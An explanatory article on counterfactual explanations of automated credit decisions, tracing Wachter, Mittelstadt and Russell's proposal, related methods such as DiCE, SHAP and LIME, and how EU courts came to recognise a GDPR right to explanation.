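# Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions: the proposal of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, DiCE and later methods

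## What is a counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the facts about a person would have had to differ for an automated system to reach a different decision about them. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender's software turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The three researchers wanted people to be able to understand, contest and change automated decisions without the decision-maker having to disclose how its software works.

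Counterfactual explanations generally take roughly this form: the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v1, v2 and so on. If those variables had taken the values v1′, v2′ and so on, with all the others unchanged, the model would have returned score p′. The counterfactual is the altered application, with £45,000 where the real one has £30,000. Researchers usually write it as x′ and the original input as x.

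A rejected loan application could be changed in many ways that would get it approved, but most of these changes are useless as explanations. An applicant learns nothing from being told that a millionaire would have got the loan. Wachter and colleagues therefore borrow the idea of the closest possible world from philosophy. Their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible while still changing the result.

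### The model behind the decision

The software in the example is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Its input for each applicant is a row of numbers from a table in which each column is a feature, such as income, age or account balance. The classifier computes a score from the row, often an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, and the lender approves applicants whose score reaches a threshold.

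Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a model simple enough to work out by hand. It adds the applicant's salary to five times the bank balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000 and is refused. Raising either the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000 would bring the score to $225,000. On a graph of salary against balance, the combinations that score exactly $225,000 form a straight line. This is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision switches, and finding a counterfactual means finding a point on the other side of it. With more features the line becomes a surface, and in most modern models the surface bends.

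In a real model, a training procedure sets numbers like the 1 and the 5, which are called weights. A developer supplies past cases whose outcomes are known, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit those outcomes. The loss measures how badly they fit. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it, for a single example, as the difference between the prediction and the correct label. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training by gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slopes again, and repeats this for thousands of rounds.

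One can also keep the weights fixed and measure how the score changes with the inputs. In the hand-worked model, an extra dollar in the bank adds five points to the score and an extra dollar of salary adds one. Wachter and colleagues use such rates of change, or gradients, to search for counterfactuals.

All of this requires numbers, so categories such as occupation have to be encoded. If a developer coded nurses as 1, teachers as 2 and plumbers as 3, the model would treat a teacher as halfway between a nurse and a plumber. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. A teacher becomes 0, 1, 0. A search that moves through the data in small steps can then reach rows such as 0.5, 0.5, 0, which don't correspond to any occupation.

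### What a refused applicant might hear

The lender could describe how the model works inside. A complete description is easy to give for a weighted sum of two features. For a neural network with more than ten million parameters, Wachter and colleagues doubt that a description meaningful to a layperson exists. They avoid this problem by describing the external facts on which the algorithm's output depended instead of its internal state.

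The lender could instead name the features that mattered most. United States credit law has long required something similar. A lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons, in practice no more than four, from a familiar stock such as insufficient income or length of employment. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the official guidance suggests picking these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average of other applicants. This comparison does not use the decision boundary, so an applicant may hear about her most extreme deficiency when a smaller one would have been easier to repair. The notice does not have to give a direction either, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

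A popular method called SHAP ranks features more systematically. It gives each feature a weight by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score that each one brings. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) constructed a case in which the feature with the largest weight never affects the decision. The case has three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, and a score of A + B + 10AC + 10BC. The system acts if the score is at least 1. When all three features are present (so each equals 1), the score is 22, and SHAP assigns a weight of 10 to C and 6 each to A and B. Without C the score is still 2, so the system still acts. The only way to reverse the decision is to remove both A and B.

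If SHAP explains the decision instead of the score, it correctly gives C a weight of zero, and A and B one half each. But A and B also get one half each under a different rule, on which the system acts only if both are present, so that removing either one is enough to stop it. Someone who sees only the weights therefore cannot tell whether one change is enough or two are needed. These are toy examples, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues grant that nobody designed importance weights to explain decisions, but they report the same kind of mismatch in three case studies with real business data. The top-ranked feature may also be one that a person cannot change, such as gender or race, as Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) note in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper that introduced DiCE.

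Unlike these rankings, a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant about a change that would have been sufficient. Researchers disagree about whether it also tells her why the lender refused. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, think it doesn't, at least not explicitly, because it answers the separate question of what to do differently. Fernández-Loría and colleagues treat it as an answer to "why", since they consider the inputs without which the system would have decided otherwise to be the causes of the decision. The disagreement is partly about what "why" means. An applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough knows something on which her refusal depended. But as Barocas and colleagues observe, she may never learn that other features also counted heavily against her.

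### A claim about the model, not about the world

Anyone with access to the model can easily check the claim that an income of £45,000 would have won the loan by changing that one number in the application and running the model again. The claim is causal, but only about how the input affects the output. It can be true even if the model makes its decision on a bad basis. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. That trust would vanish if the birthday were different, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

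A counterfactual may not correctly predict what happens if the applicant actually goes on to earn £45,000. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender whose model uses both income and length of employment. A better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets their length of employment to zero, so the model may refuse them again. A counterfactual can also overstate the change needed. In the example from Karimi and colleagues, suppose that people looking for a home save 30 per cent of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 in savings, and the applicant reaches the required $225,000 with a salary of $85,000, rather than the $100,000 given by the counterfactual.

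Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal relations between features because an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. Such a model may also be unnecessary for someone checking a lender's records for mistakes, who can reasonably treat an error in the income field as independent of an error in the age field. The omission is a bigger problem for someone who wants advice on what to do next, because changing one feature may change others.

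Applicants also tend to read more into the statement than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who is told that she would get the loan if she had $14,000. She will probably assume that $20,000would also be enough, and that the answer will still hold two years later, when she has saved the money and is 34. Neither assumption follows from what she was told. The decision boundary of a random forest, a common type of model for tabular data, can be so jagged that moving further in the recommended direction leads to another refusal. The second assumption also depends on the lender keeping the same model while she saves.

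### Five criteria

A single refusal has many possible counterfactuals, so researchers need ways to tell better ones from worse. Five criteria recur, here with the loan as the example:

- *Validity* is whether the model really gives the counterfactual the desired decision: with £45,000 entered as the income, it must approve.
- *Proximity* is how close the counterfactual lies to the original application under a chosen distance: £45,000 is closer to £30,000 than £60,000 is.
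- *Sparsity* is how few features the counterfactual changes: income alone is sparser than income, savings and occupation together.
- *Diversity* is how much the counterfactuals in a set differ from one another: a higher income and a smaller loan are two real options, £45,000 and £45,500 hardly are.
- *Plausibility* is whether the counterfactual resembles cases that occur in the data: a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment does not.

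Sparsity and proximity are simple to compute. Sparsity is the number of altered features, and proximity is often the sum of the absolute differences between x and x′. Plausibility has no agreed formula. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) use the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the training data. In *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) instead fit a statistical model of the data and calculate how probable the counterfactual is under it.

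The criteria can also conflict, as proximity and sparsity do in the hand-worked loan model. The sparse solution adds $5,000 to the balance and leaves the salary unchanged. The nearest point on the boundary in straight-line distance is slightly closer, at about $4,900, but reaching it requires the applicant to change two things, with roughly $960 more in salary and $4,810 more in the bank. This conflict depends on the choice of distance. If distance is the sum of absolute differences, for example, the sparse solution is also the nearest.

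Making a counterfactual plausible can also require a larger change to the input. Verma and colleagues illustrate this with two routes across a decision boundary, a short one that ends in a region with no real cases and a longer one that stays among them. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that greater plausibility often meant less diversity, especially where features depend strongly on one another. This is to be expected, because if income, age and length of employment rise together in the data, there are fewer realistic ways to vary them.

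According to Furman and colleagues, the earliest methods aimed mainly at validity and proximity, and researchers added the other criteria after these two alone often produced unrealistic suggestions. None of the five criteria measures what people think of an explanation. When Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 participants to rate 85 counterfactuals, the ratings correlated only weakly with the computed metrics, and the pattern varied between datasets. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. Its results cast doubt on using any of the metrics as a stand-in for human judgement, but do not show that the metrics are irrelevant.

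### The forerunner: removing words from documents

The closest ancestor of the idea came from advertising. Companies do not want their advertisements to appear on pornographic or hateful web pages, so classifiers screen the pages, and a publisher or advertiser may want to know why a classifier blocked a particular page. A list of weights for every word in the vocabulary, which can run to millions of entries, would be too long to help. In *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2011) aimed to explain such decisions one document at a time. The later journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a set of words whose removal from the document changes the class the classifier assigns, when removing only some of those words would not.

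The classifier in their study would no longer have labelled one page "adult" if six words had been missing from it. One of the six was "welcome", which makes sense because adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age. The explanations typically contained about a dozen words.

Wachter and colleagues call Martens and Provost's work the most closely related in machine learning, but they hold that it is tied to documents and does not extend easily to continuous quantities such as income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, reject that as a misreading. They "remove" an income by replacing it with a default value such as the population average. If the lender would then have approved the application, the low income explains the refusal. Martens and Provost did describe their definition as specifically tailored to document classification, but its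 logic does carry over to continuous quantities, though it yields a different kind of explanation. Because the replacement value is fixed in advance, the applicant learns that her below-average income was decisive, but not that £45,000 would have been enough, since finding that figure requires a search over income values.

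## Why did Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose it?

Before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, lawyers and computer scientists argued over whether it would give people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. According to the University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, there was a rumour that the regulation would ban any machine-learning system whose logic nobody could fully explain. Wachter, who works on law, Mittelstadt, an ethicist, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had already argued that the GDPR contains no such right. Wachter and Mittelstadt then worked with Russell, a machine-learning researcher, on what companies could usefully tell people even without one.

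### Four obstacles to opening the black box

Wachter and colleagues saw two legal obstacles to a right to have a system's internal logic explained. The word "explanation" appears only once in the GDPR, in Recital 71, and recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not legally binding. Even a binding right would cover few decisions, because the relevant safeguards apply only when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. They don't apply, for example, when a loan officer seriously weighs the software's score along with other evidence.

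Explaining a complex model to laypeople, who can hold only about seven items in working memory, was also technically difficult. Finally, companies had reasons to resist disclosure, which could expose trade secrets or other people's personal data and let applicants game the rules.

To get around the obstacles to explaining automated decisions, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell asked what the person wants to do with an explanation. A counterfactual explanation avoids much of the technical and commercial difficulty because it discloses so little. It neither creates a binding right to an explanation nor widens a narrow one, so the legal obstacles remain unless companies volunteer explanations.

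### What a refused applicant could do with it

Wachter and colleagues say explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better one. For example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 might learn that the lender would have approved her if she had earned £45,000.

On Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's reading of the GDPR, a lender owes a loan applicant only a general account of what kinds of data it uses, why they are relevant and how a low credit rating might affect her. It could publish the same notice for every customer before making any decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on what the law requires here. If the lender refuses her, a counterfactual adds a fact about her own case, such as that the refusal depended on her income. Wachter and Russell described this gain differently. In the University of Sydney's 2018 interview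 *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?*, Wachter said of counterfactuals, "They don't explain why something happened, but they explain what happened." Russell called them a major step forward in answering "why".

The GDPR gives her a right to contest the refusal if it was solely automated, and a right to correct inaccurate data. But the lender need not tell her which data mattered, so she might have to check tens of thousands of items. With the counterfactual, she knows to check the income field. If she earns £45,000 and somebody mistyped the figure, she can show that the record is wrong and that the error led to the refusal.

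The GDPR does not settle how the lender must then remake the decision. Wachter and colleagues describe four possible models:

- An employee decides afresh and ignores the software. An explanation of the old decision has no practical effect on the new one, and the applicant loses the safeguards against automated decisions because a human has now decided.
- An employee decides after considering the software's assessment, the applicant's objections or both. The explanation can help her frame those objections, but she again loses the safeguards.
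- An employee checks the data and the processing, and the software decides again. The explanation helps to locate errors, and the safeguards still apply.
- The software decides again without any human involvement. The applicant can use the explanation to get an error corrected, and she can contest the new result too.

The choice depends partly on whether the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision must be used together. Wachter and colleagues thought it might be most sensible to let people use each right separately, but they considered the question open.

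If the income figure is correct, however, a challenge will probably fail, and the applicant may prefer to apply again when her circumstances improve. The GDPR does not address this aim. The counterfactual lets her judge whether a pay rise would make a new application worthwhile, provided that the lender still uses the same model and nothing else about her has changed. Earning more than £45,000 would not guarantee approval, because even a change in tax bracket could lead to a refusal at a higher income, as Mittelstadt noted in the interview.

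### Why the explanations would be "unconditional"

The proposal drops the conditions that the GDPR attaches to its safeguards. A company would give a counterfactual explanation to anyone who asked, whether or not the decision was favourable, was fully automated or had significant effects. The explanations are "unconditional" only in the sense that anyone may have one, since each still assumes that everything else about the applicant stays the same. Wachter and colleagues preferred this voluntary practice to waiting years for courts to resolve the uncertainties in the law.

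Counterfactual explanations might also help people who receive a favourable decision. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), most of them at Accenture, used 9,870 applications for home-equity credit to search for small changes that would bring an approved applicant to the decision boundary. In one example, the model would have refused the applicant if three measures of existing debt had stood at 55, 93 and 68. The researchers present the gap between these figures and the applicant's own as a safety margin, which could help someone who is thinking of borrowing more. If the decision boundary is jagged, though, the model could also refuse an applicant whose figures stay within the margin.

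### The step from philosophy

A counterfactual explanation does not describe how the model works, so Wachter and colleagues had to argue that it counts as an explanation. They started from the traditional philosophical account of knowledge as justified true belief. A justification is a kind of explanation because it answers the question "why do you believe that?"

Some philosophers hold that knowledge must also meet a condition called sensitivity, which means that if p were false, S would not believe that p. Robert Nozick defended this condition in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* illustrates it with a mirage. You see what looks like water in the desert, and there happens to be water at that spot. Your belief is true, but you would have held it even if there had been no water, so it does not seem to be knowledge.

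Wachter and colleagues change the condition to "If q were false, S would not believe p." In the loan case, S is the lender's model, p is the claim that the applicant is a bad risk, and q is the fact that she earns £30,000. If the model would have reached a different result if q were false, q explains the result.

The analogy is fairly loose. Nozick's condition tests whether someone would still hold a belief if it were false, while the altered version tests only what the belief depends on. The belief may be false or badly founded, as in the Capricorn example. The looseness is also an advantage, because most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. One reason is that it implies a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This objection doesn't apply to the altered version, which doesn't imply that the model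 knows anything.

The phrase "closest possible world" comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's work on counterfactual statements. On their account, "if A had been the case, C would have been" is true when C holds in the closest worlds where A holds. To evaluate such a statement, one starts with the condition and checks the result. A counterfactual search instead starts with the desired result, such as an approved loan, and looks for the application closest to the original that produces it.

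The search also needs to find only one such application. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, contrast this with closest-world reasoning, which considers all the nearest cases with a different result. In a loan version of their small logical example, a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings, and refuses an applicant who has only a job. Either savings or a guarantor would have been enough. A full closest-world explanation mentions both, but a search that stops at the first answer gives her only one.

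The proposal also depends on what "closest" means. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that Lewis himself admitted that the similarity between worlds was underspecified, and that this was the weakness of his theory. Wachter and colleagues use a numerical distance instead, which makes the comparison precise, but somebody has to choose the distance. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that such choices have ethical implications. For example, the data alone can't determine whether earning £15,000 more is a smaller change than paying off a debt, and the answer affects the explanation the applicant receives. Wachter and colleagues left the choice to the circumstances of each case and to future research.

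### The case against local approximations

Early rule-based programs gave explanations that were close to counterfactuals. A program might recommend a tax cut because inflation was high and there was a trade deficit, which implies that it would not have recommended one if inflation had been lower or if there had been no deficit. By 2017, most research on explaining machine learning focused instead on building simple models that imitate a complex one near a single decision. The best-known method of this type, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), weights each feature by its local influence.

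Wachter and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. They give the example of a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing north is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, and on a very long one the driver may do best to ignore the compass and find the motorway.

An appendix to their paper illustrates this with a score that depends on a single variable. The score follows a curve that rises and falls, and they draw several straight-line approximations around the same starting point, each covering a different range. Some of the lines slope in opposite directions. Suppose a person wants a score of −10 or lower. The line that matches the curve's exact slope at the starting point predicts −10 when the variable is −2.5, but the true score there is 91.5. Two other lines are flat and predict a score of 0 everywhere.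 A fourth predicts −10 near 0.9, where the curve has a local peak. The counterfactual gives a value of 2.15, which does meet the target.

The example is a somewhat unfair test of straight-line approximations. Wachter and colleagues chose a very uneven curve, and a local approximation is meant to be accurate only close to the starting point. The counterfactual also has an advantage because the search for it uses the real curve. Wachter and colleagues concede that the two methods are generally incomparable, and that a counterfactual does not help someone who wants to know the local slope. Their argument is stronger as a warning that lay readers cannot tell where an approximation stops being accurate.

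Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) took this further in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They liken local approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers because they know at which scales it fails. They also show that one weight per feature can mislead even in a simple case, because no single number captures how much wings matter when you identify a creature. Suppose you believe that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Hearing that it has three wings won't change your mind, since it may have lost one, but two wings might suggest a fly. To believe it was a spider, you would need to hear that it had eight legs and no wings.

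### How it would work in practice

Lenders replace their models, and a counterfactual has to come from the model that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that companies either compute counterfactuals at the time of each decision or archive a copy of the model to compute them later. They favour automating the process, for example through an auditing interface that a company could offer so that individuals or trusted third parties can request counterfactuals or compute them directly. They do not specify who would pay for it.

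A company could also promise by contract to give the applicant the decision she wants if she meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period. Such a promise would matter most if the company retrained its model in the meantime.

Wachter and colleagues want people to receive several different counterfactuals, because a single one may mention only a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change. But they also assume reasonable limits on the number, so that the answers do not reveal trade secrets or make the system easy to game. These aims conflict because every additional counterfactual reveals a little more about the decision boundary, and Wachter and colleagues do not say how many would be too many.

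### The limits they conceded

Wachter and colleagues call counterfactuals a minimal form of explanation and say they may not be enough where people need to understand how a system functions. They also warn against relying on counterfactuals for images, where barely visible changes can alter the classification.

Counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias, which requires analyzing many decisions. If a single counterfactual changes the applicant's race, as some did in the researchers' own test on law students, it shows that the decision depended on race, although this alone does not prove illegal discrimination. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

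In their second paper, Mittelstadt and colleagues add that whoever selects the explanation can choose one that discourages a challenge. If a change in either income or postcode would have reversed a refusal, a lender worried about discrimination claims might prefer to mention income.

### Who adopted the idea

The University of Oxford prepared a case study of the work for the United Kingdom's 2021 assessment of university research. It lists Google, IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and the drone insurer Flock as companies that had implemented counterfactual explanations, which Vodafone used in its "Just 4U" payment plans. It also credits the work with influencing guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and from the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities. Universities write these case studies to demonstrate the impact of their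 research, so they have an incentive to present it favourably. The summary names Amazon among the adopters of Wachter's work, but according to the details, Amazon adopted a statistical test for bias that she had helped to develop, not counterfactual explanations.

Google's main example is the What-If Tool, released in September 2018, which lets users edit a case and see how a model's prediction changes. According to the case study, Google acknowledged the 2017 paper as a basis for the tool. However, the tool finds counterfactuals by a simpler method. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), a description of a software package, it returns the most similar existing case that the model places in a different class. It would therefore compare a refused applicant with a real approved one, who may differ from her in many ways.

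Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), who developed the What-If Tool, report in *The What-If Tool* that in practice they limited its audience to people with some experience of machine learning, such as data scientists, product managers and computer science students. They had also hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups, but users needed a trained model and a dataset. The case study, by contrast, describes the tool as a way for ordinary consumers to understand black-box decisions.

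## Does European law now require such explanations?

Under the GDPR, people can demand an explanation of a decision that software makes alone and that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice established this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), whereas Wachter and colleagues had denied in 2017 that the GDPR gave such a right. The explanation does not have to be a counterfactual, but the Court said that something very close to one might be sufficient in cases such as credit scoring.

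### What the regulation provides

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a company to inform people about its use of their data. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks for information later. All three use the same words to require the company to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and envisaged consequences for her. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

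Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

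That list does not include an explanation. The non-binding Recital 71 describes the same safeguards and is the only place that adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Wachter and colleagues report that the European Parliament proposed including an explanation in the binding text as well, but the final version left it out.

### Two readings of "meaningful information"

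The 2017 argument was therefore mostly about Articles 13 to 15. Wachter and colleagues argued that a company has to send the notices under Articles 13 and 14 before it makes any automated decision, so the notices cannot contain the reasons for one. They also took the word "envisaged" to refer to the future.

Article 15 is harder to read this way, because an applicant can use it after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues argued that the same words must have the same meaning there. The Article 29 Working Party gave this view some official support. Its guidelines stated that a company answering an Article 15 request should give information about the envisaged consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a ...".

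Wachter and colleagues also saw no link between the right to information and the right to contest a decision. Articles 13 to 15 refer to the first and fourth paragraphs of Article 22 but not the third, which contains the right to contest. They reasoned that lawmakers would have mentioned that paragraph if the information had been meant to help people contest decisions.

Other lawyers thought the same provisions required much more. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), argued that the phrase should be read functionally, so that the information must at least enable a person to exercise her rights. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 and derived a right to "legibility", that is, to information that is transparent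 and comprehensible to the person. On either view, the applicant's need to challenge a refusal helps determine what the company must tell her. Wachter and colleagues had treated that need as a separate matter that the law did not address.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The case that settled the question began when a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the courts call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

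CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had infringed Article 15.

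CK now had a final judgment in her favour but still no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had provided no further information since the judgment. CK challenged that decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The judges there noticed that Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her credit standing was very good, while the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

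To find out what the company owed her, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages that all count alike.

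The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this against other people's scores from the six months before and after her own. In his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) put the number at 25 or more comparable cases. An Advocate General advises the Court of Justice, but the Court is not bound by that advice. Since the cases were not to be anonymised, the check would have exposed strangers' finances.

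The Vienna court referred six questions to the Court of Justice. It asked how detailed "meaningful information" has to be, and whether it must enable the person to contest the decision and check that the information is accurate. It also asked what should happen if a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could, as a rule, deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

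### Whose decision was it?

The Court of Justice first suspended the case until it had decided another one, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Credit agencies could avoid Article 22 by saying that they only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The lender could then say that its own staff had decided.

The Court closed much of this gap in December 2023 with its *SCHUFA* judgment. As Richard de la Tour summarises it, calculating the probability that someone will pay is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. Companies such as Dun & Bradstreet can therefore owe explanations even when another company sends the refusal. A case may still fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer seriously weighs the score with other evidence, but not if the officer mostly follows the score.

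### The ruling

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice first examined the wording of Article 15, which differs between the EU's languages. The Dutch version refers to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the Spanish and Polish versions emphasise the information's importance. The English "meaningful" can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also read "the logic involved" broadly, to cover all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to reach a result.

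The Court then reasoned that, when a decision is fully automated, the main purpose of the right to this information is to let a person express her view and contest the decision, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues had not found this link between receiving information and contesting a decision in the text. The Court relied on it and on Recital 71 to conclude that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it reached about them.

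Wachter and colleagues were correct that Recital 71 is not binding, but this made little difference because the judges used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used, however complicated its system is. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. This weakens the Vienna expert's position, which put the formula at the centre of the minimum list.

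The most important passage for counterfactual explanations is a single sentence about profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as creditworthiness. In it, the Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result.

The Vienna judges had noticed that the profile used by the phone operator contradicted the favourable result that Dun & Bradstreet had reported to CK. The company had to explain the difference to her. If it had never given her that profile, she could also obtain it through her right of access.

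The Court did not adopt a test proposed by its Advocate General, Richard de la Tour. Like the Court, he found a genuine right to an explanation and no duty to disclose the algorithm, but he wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The judgment requires the company to describe what it really did, but leaves open how someone like CK could tell whether the description is true. This omission is significant because a company may be able to produce several conflicting explanations of one decision.

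### Trade secrets

The GDPR protects trade secrets against requests for access, but under Recital 63 this protection should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". Dun & Bradstreet had itself decided how to weigh trade secrets against access.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must submit the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and determines how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

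Companies therefore have a practical reason to offer counterfactuals, which disclose very little. A company whose counterfactual satisfies the applicant never has to show its formula to a judge, but a judge may well ask for it if the applicant disputes that the explanation is accurate or sufficient.

### What it means for the 2017 proposal

The Court rejected the legal premise of the proposal but accepted much of its practical advice. Wachter and colleagues had worried that a duty to explain a system's internal logic to laypeople could rule out many standard machine-learning methods. The judgment avoids this outcome because, although companies must explain even very complex systems, the explanation can be much simpler than a description of the system.

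The Court's endorsement is limited. It did not use the word "counterfactual", and it said only that a national court "could" find such information sufficient. Companies can still try other kinds of explanation. Priit Pikamäe, the Advocate General in *SCHUFA*, had recommended explaining the method and the reasons for the result, generally including the factors that a company considers and their weight "on an aggregate level". An applicant who receives these weights may still not know which change would have been enough to alter the result.

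It is also doubtful whether a single counterfactual would satisfy the judgment. An applicant who is told that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 learns that the lender used her income, but not that it also used her age and postcode. The Court wants her to understand which of her data went into the decision. A cautious lender would add a list of those data, or give several counterfactuals that together cover the important ones. Explaining how far "a variation" in the data would have changed the result could even mean giving a range of values for each feature. The Court did not specify how many variations a company has to describe, or who chooses them.

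A company can pick a counterfactual that discourages a challenge, as Mittelstadt and colleagues had warned. If Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only that she would have passed with a different address, she would not have found out whether her sex had also counted against her. A counterfactual about her age would be no use as advice, since she cannot change it, but it could help her contest the decision.

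The proposal is still broader than the law, because the right the Court recognised covers only fully automated decisions with significant effects.

### The plan to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The article would have set out when companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The Commission also wanted to clarify the exception for contracts, so that a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it.

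The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have been reluctant to give up the existing structure. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the governments' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22 altogether. In April, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a new text that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but restored the clarification about contracts.

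The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), takes the same approach. People would keep the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, as well as the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. According to a recital, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The draft would keep the provisions from which the Court derived the right to an explanation. Companies might automate more decisions about contracts, and they would have to explain those decisions too.

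A less noticed amendment could affect applicants more directly. The Commission wanted to let companies charge for or refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might have used this against someone who wanted an explanation to challenge a rejection. The May draft instead covers cases where the company can demonstrate an "abusive intention", for example when someone provokes a refusal to claim compensation. But its examples also include a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which companies could try to invoke against an applicant preparing a lawsuit.

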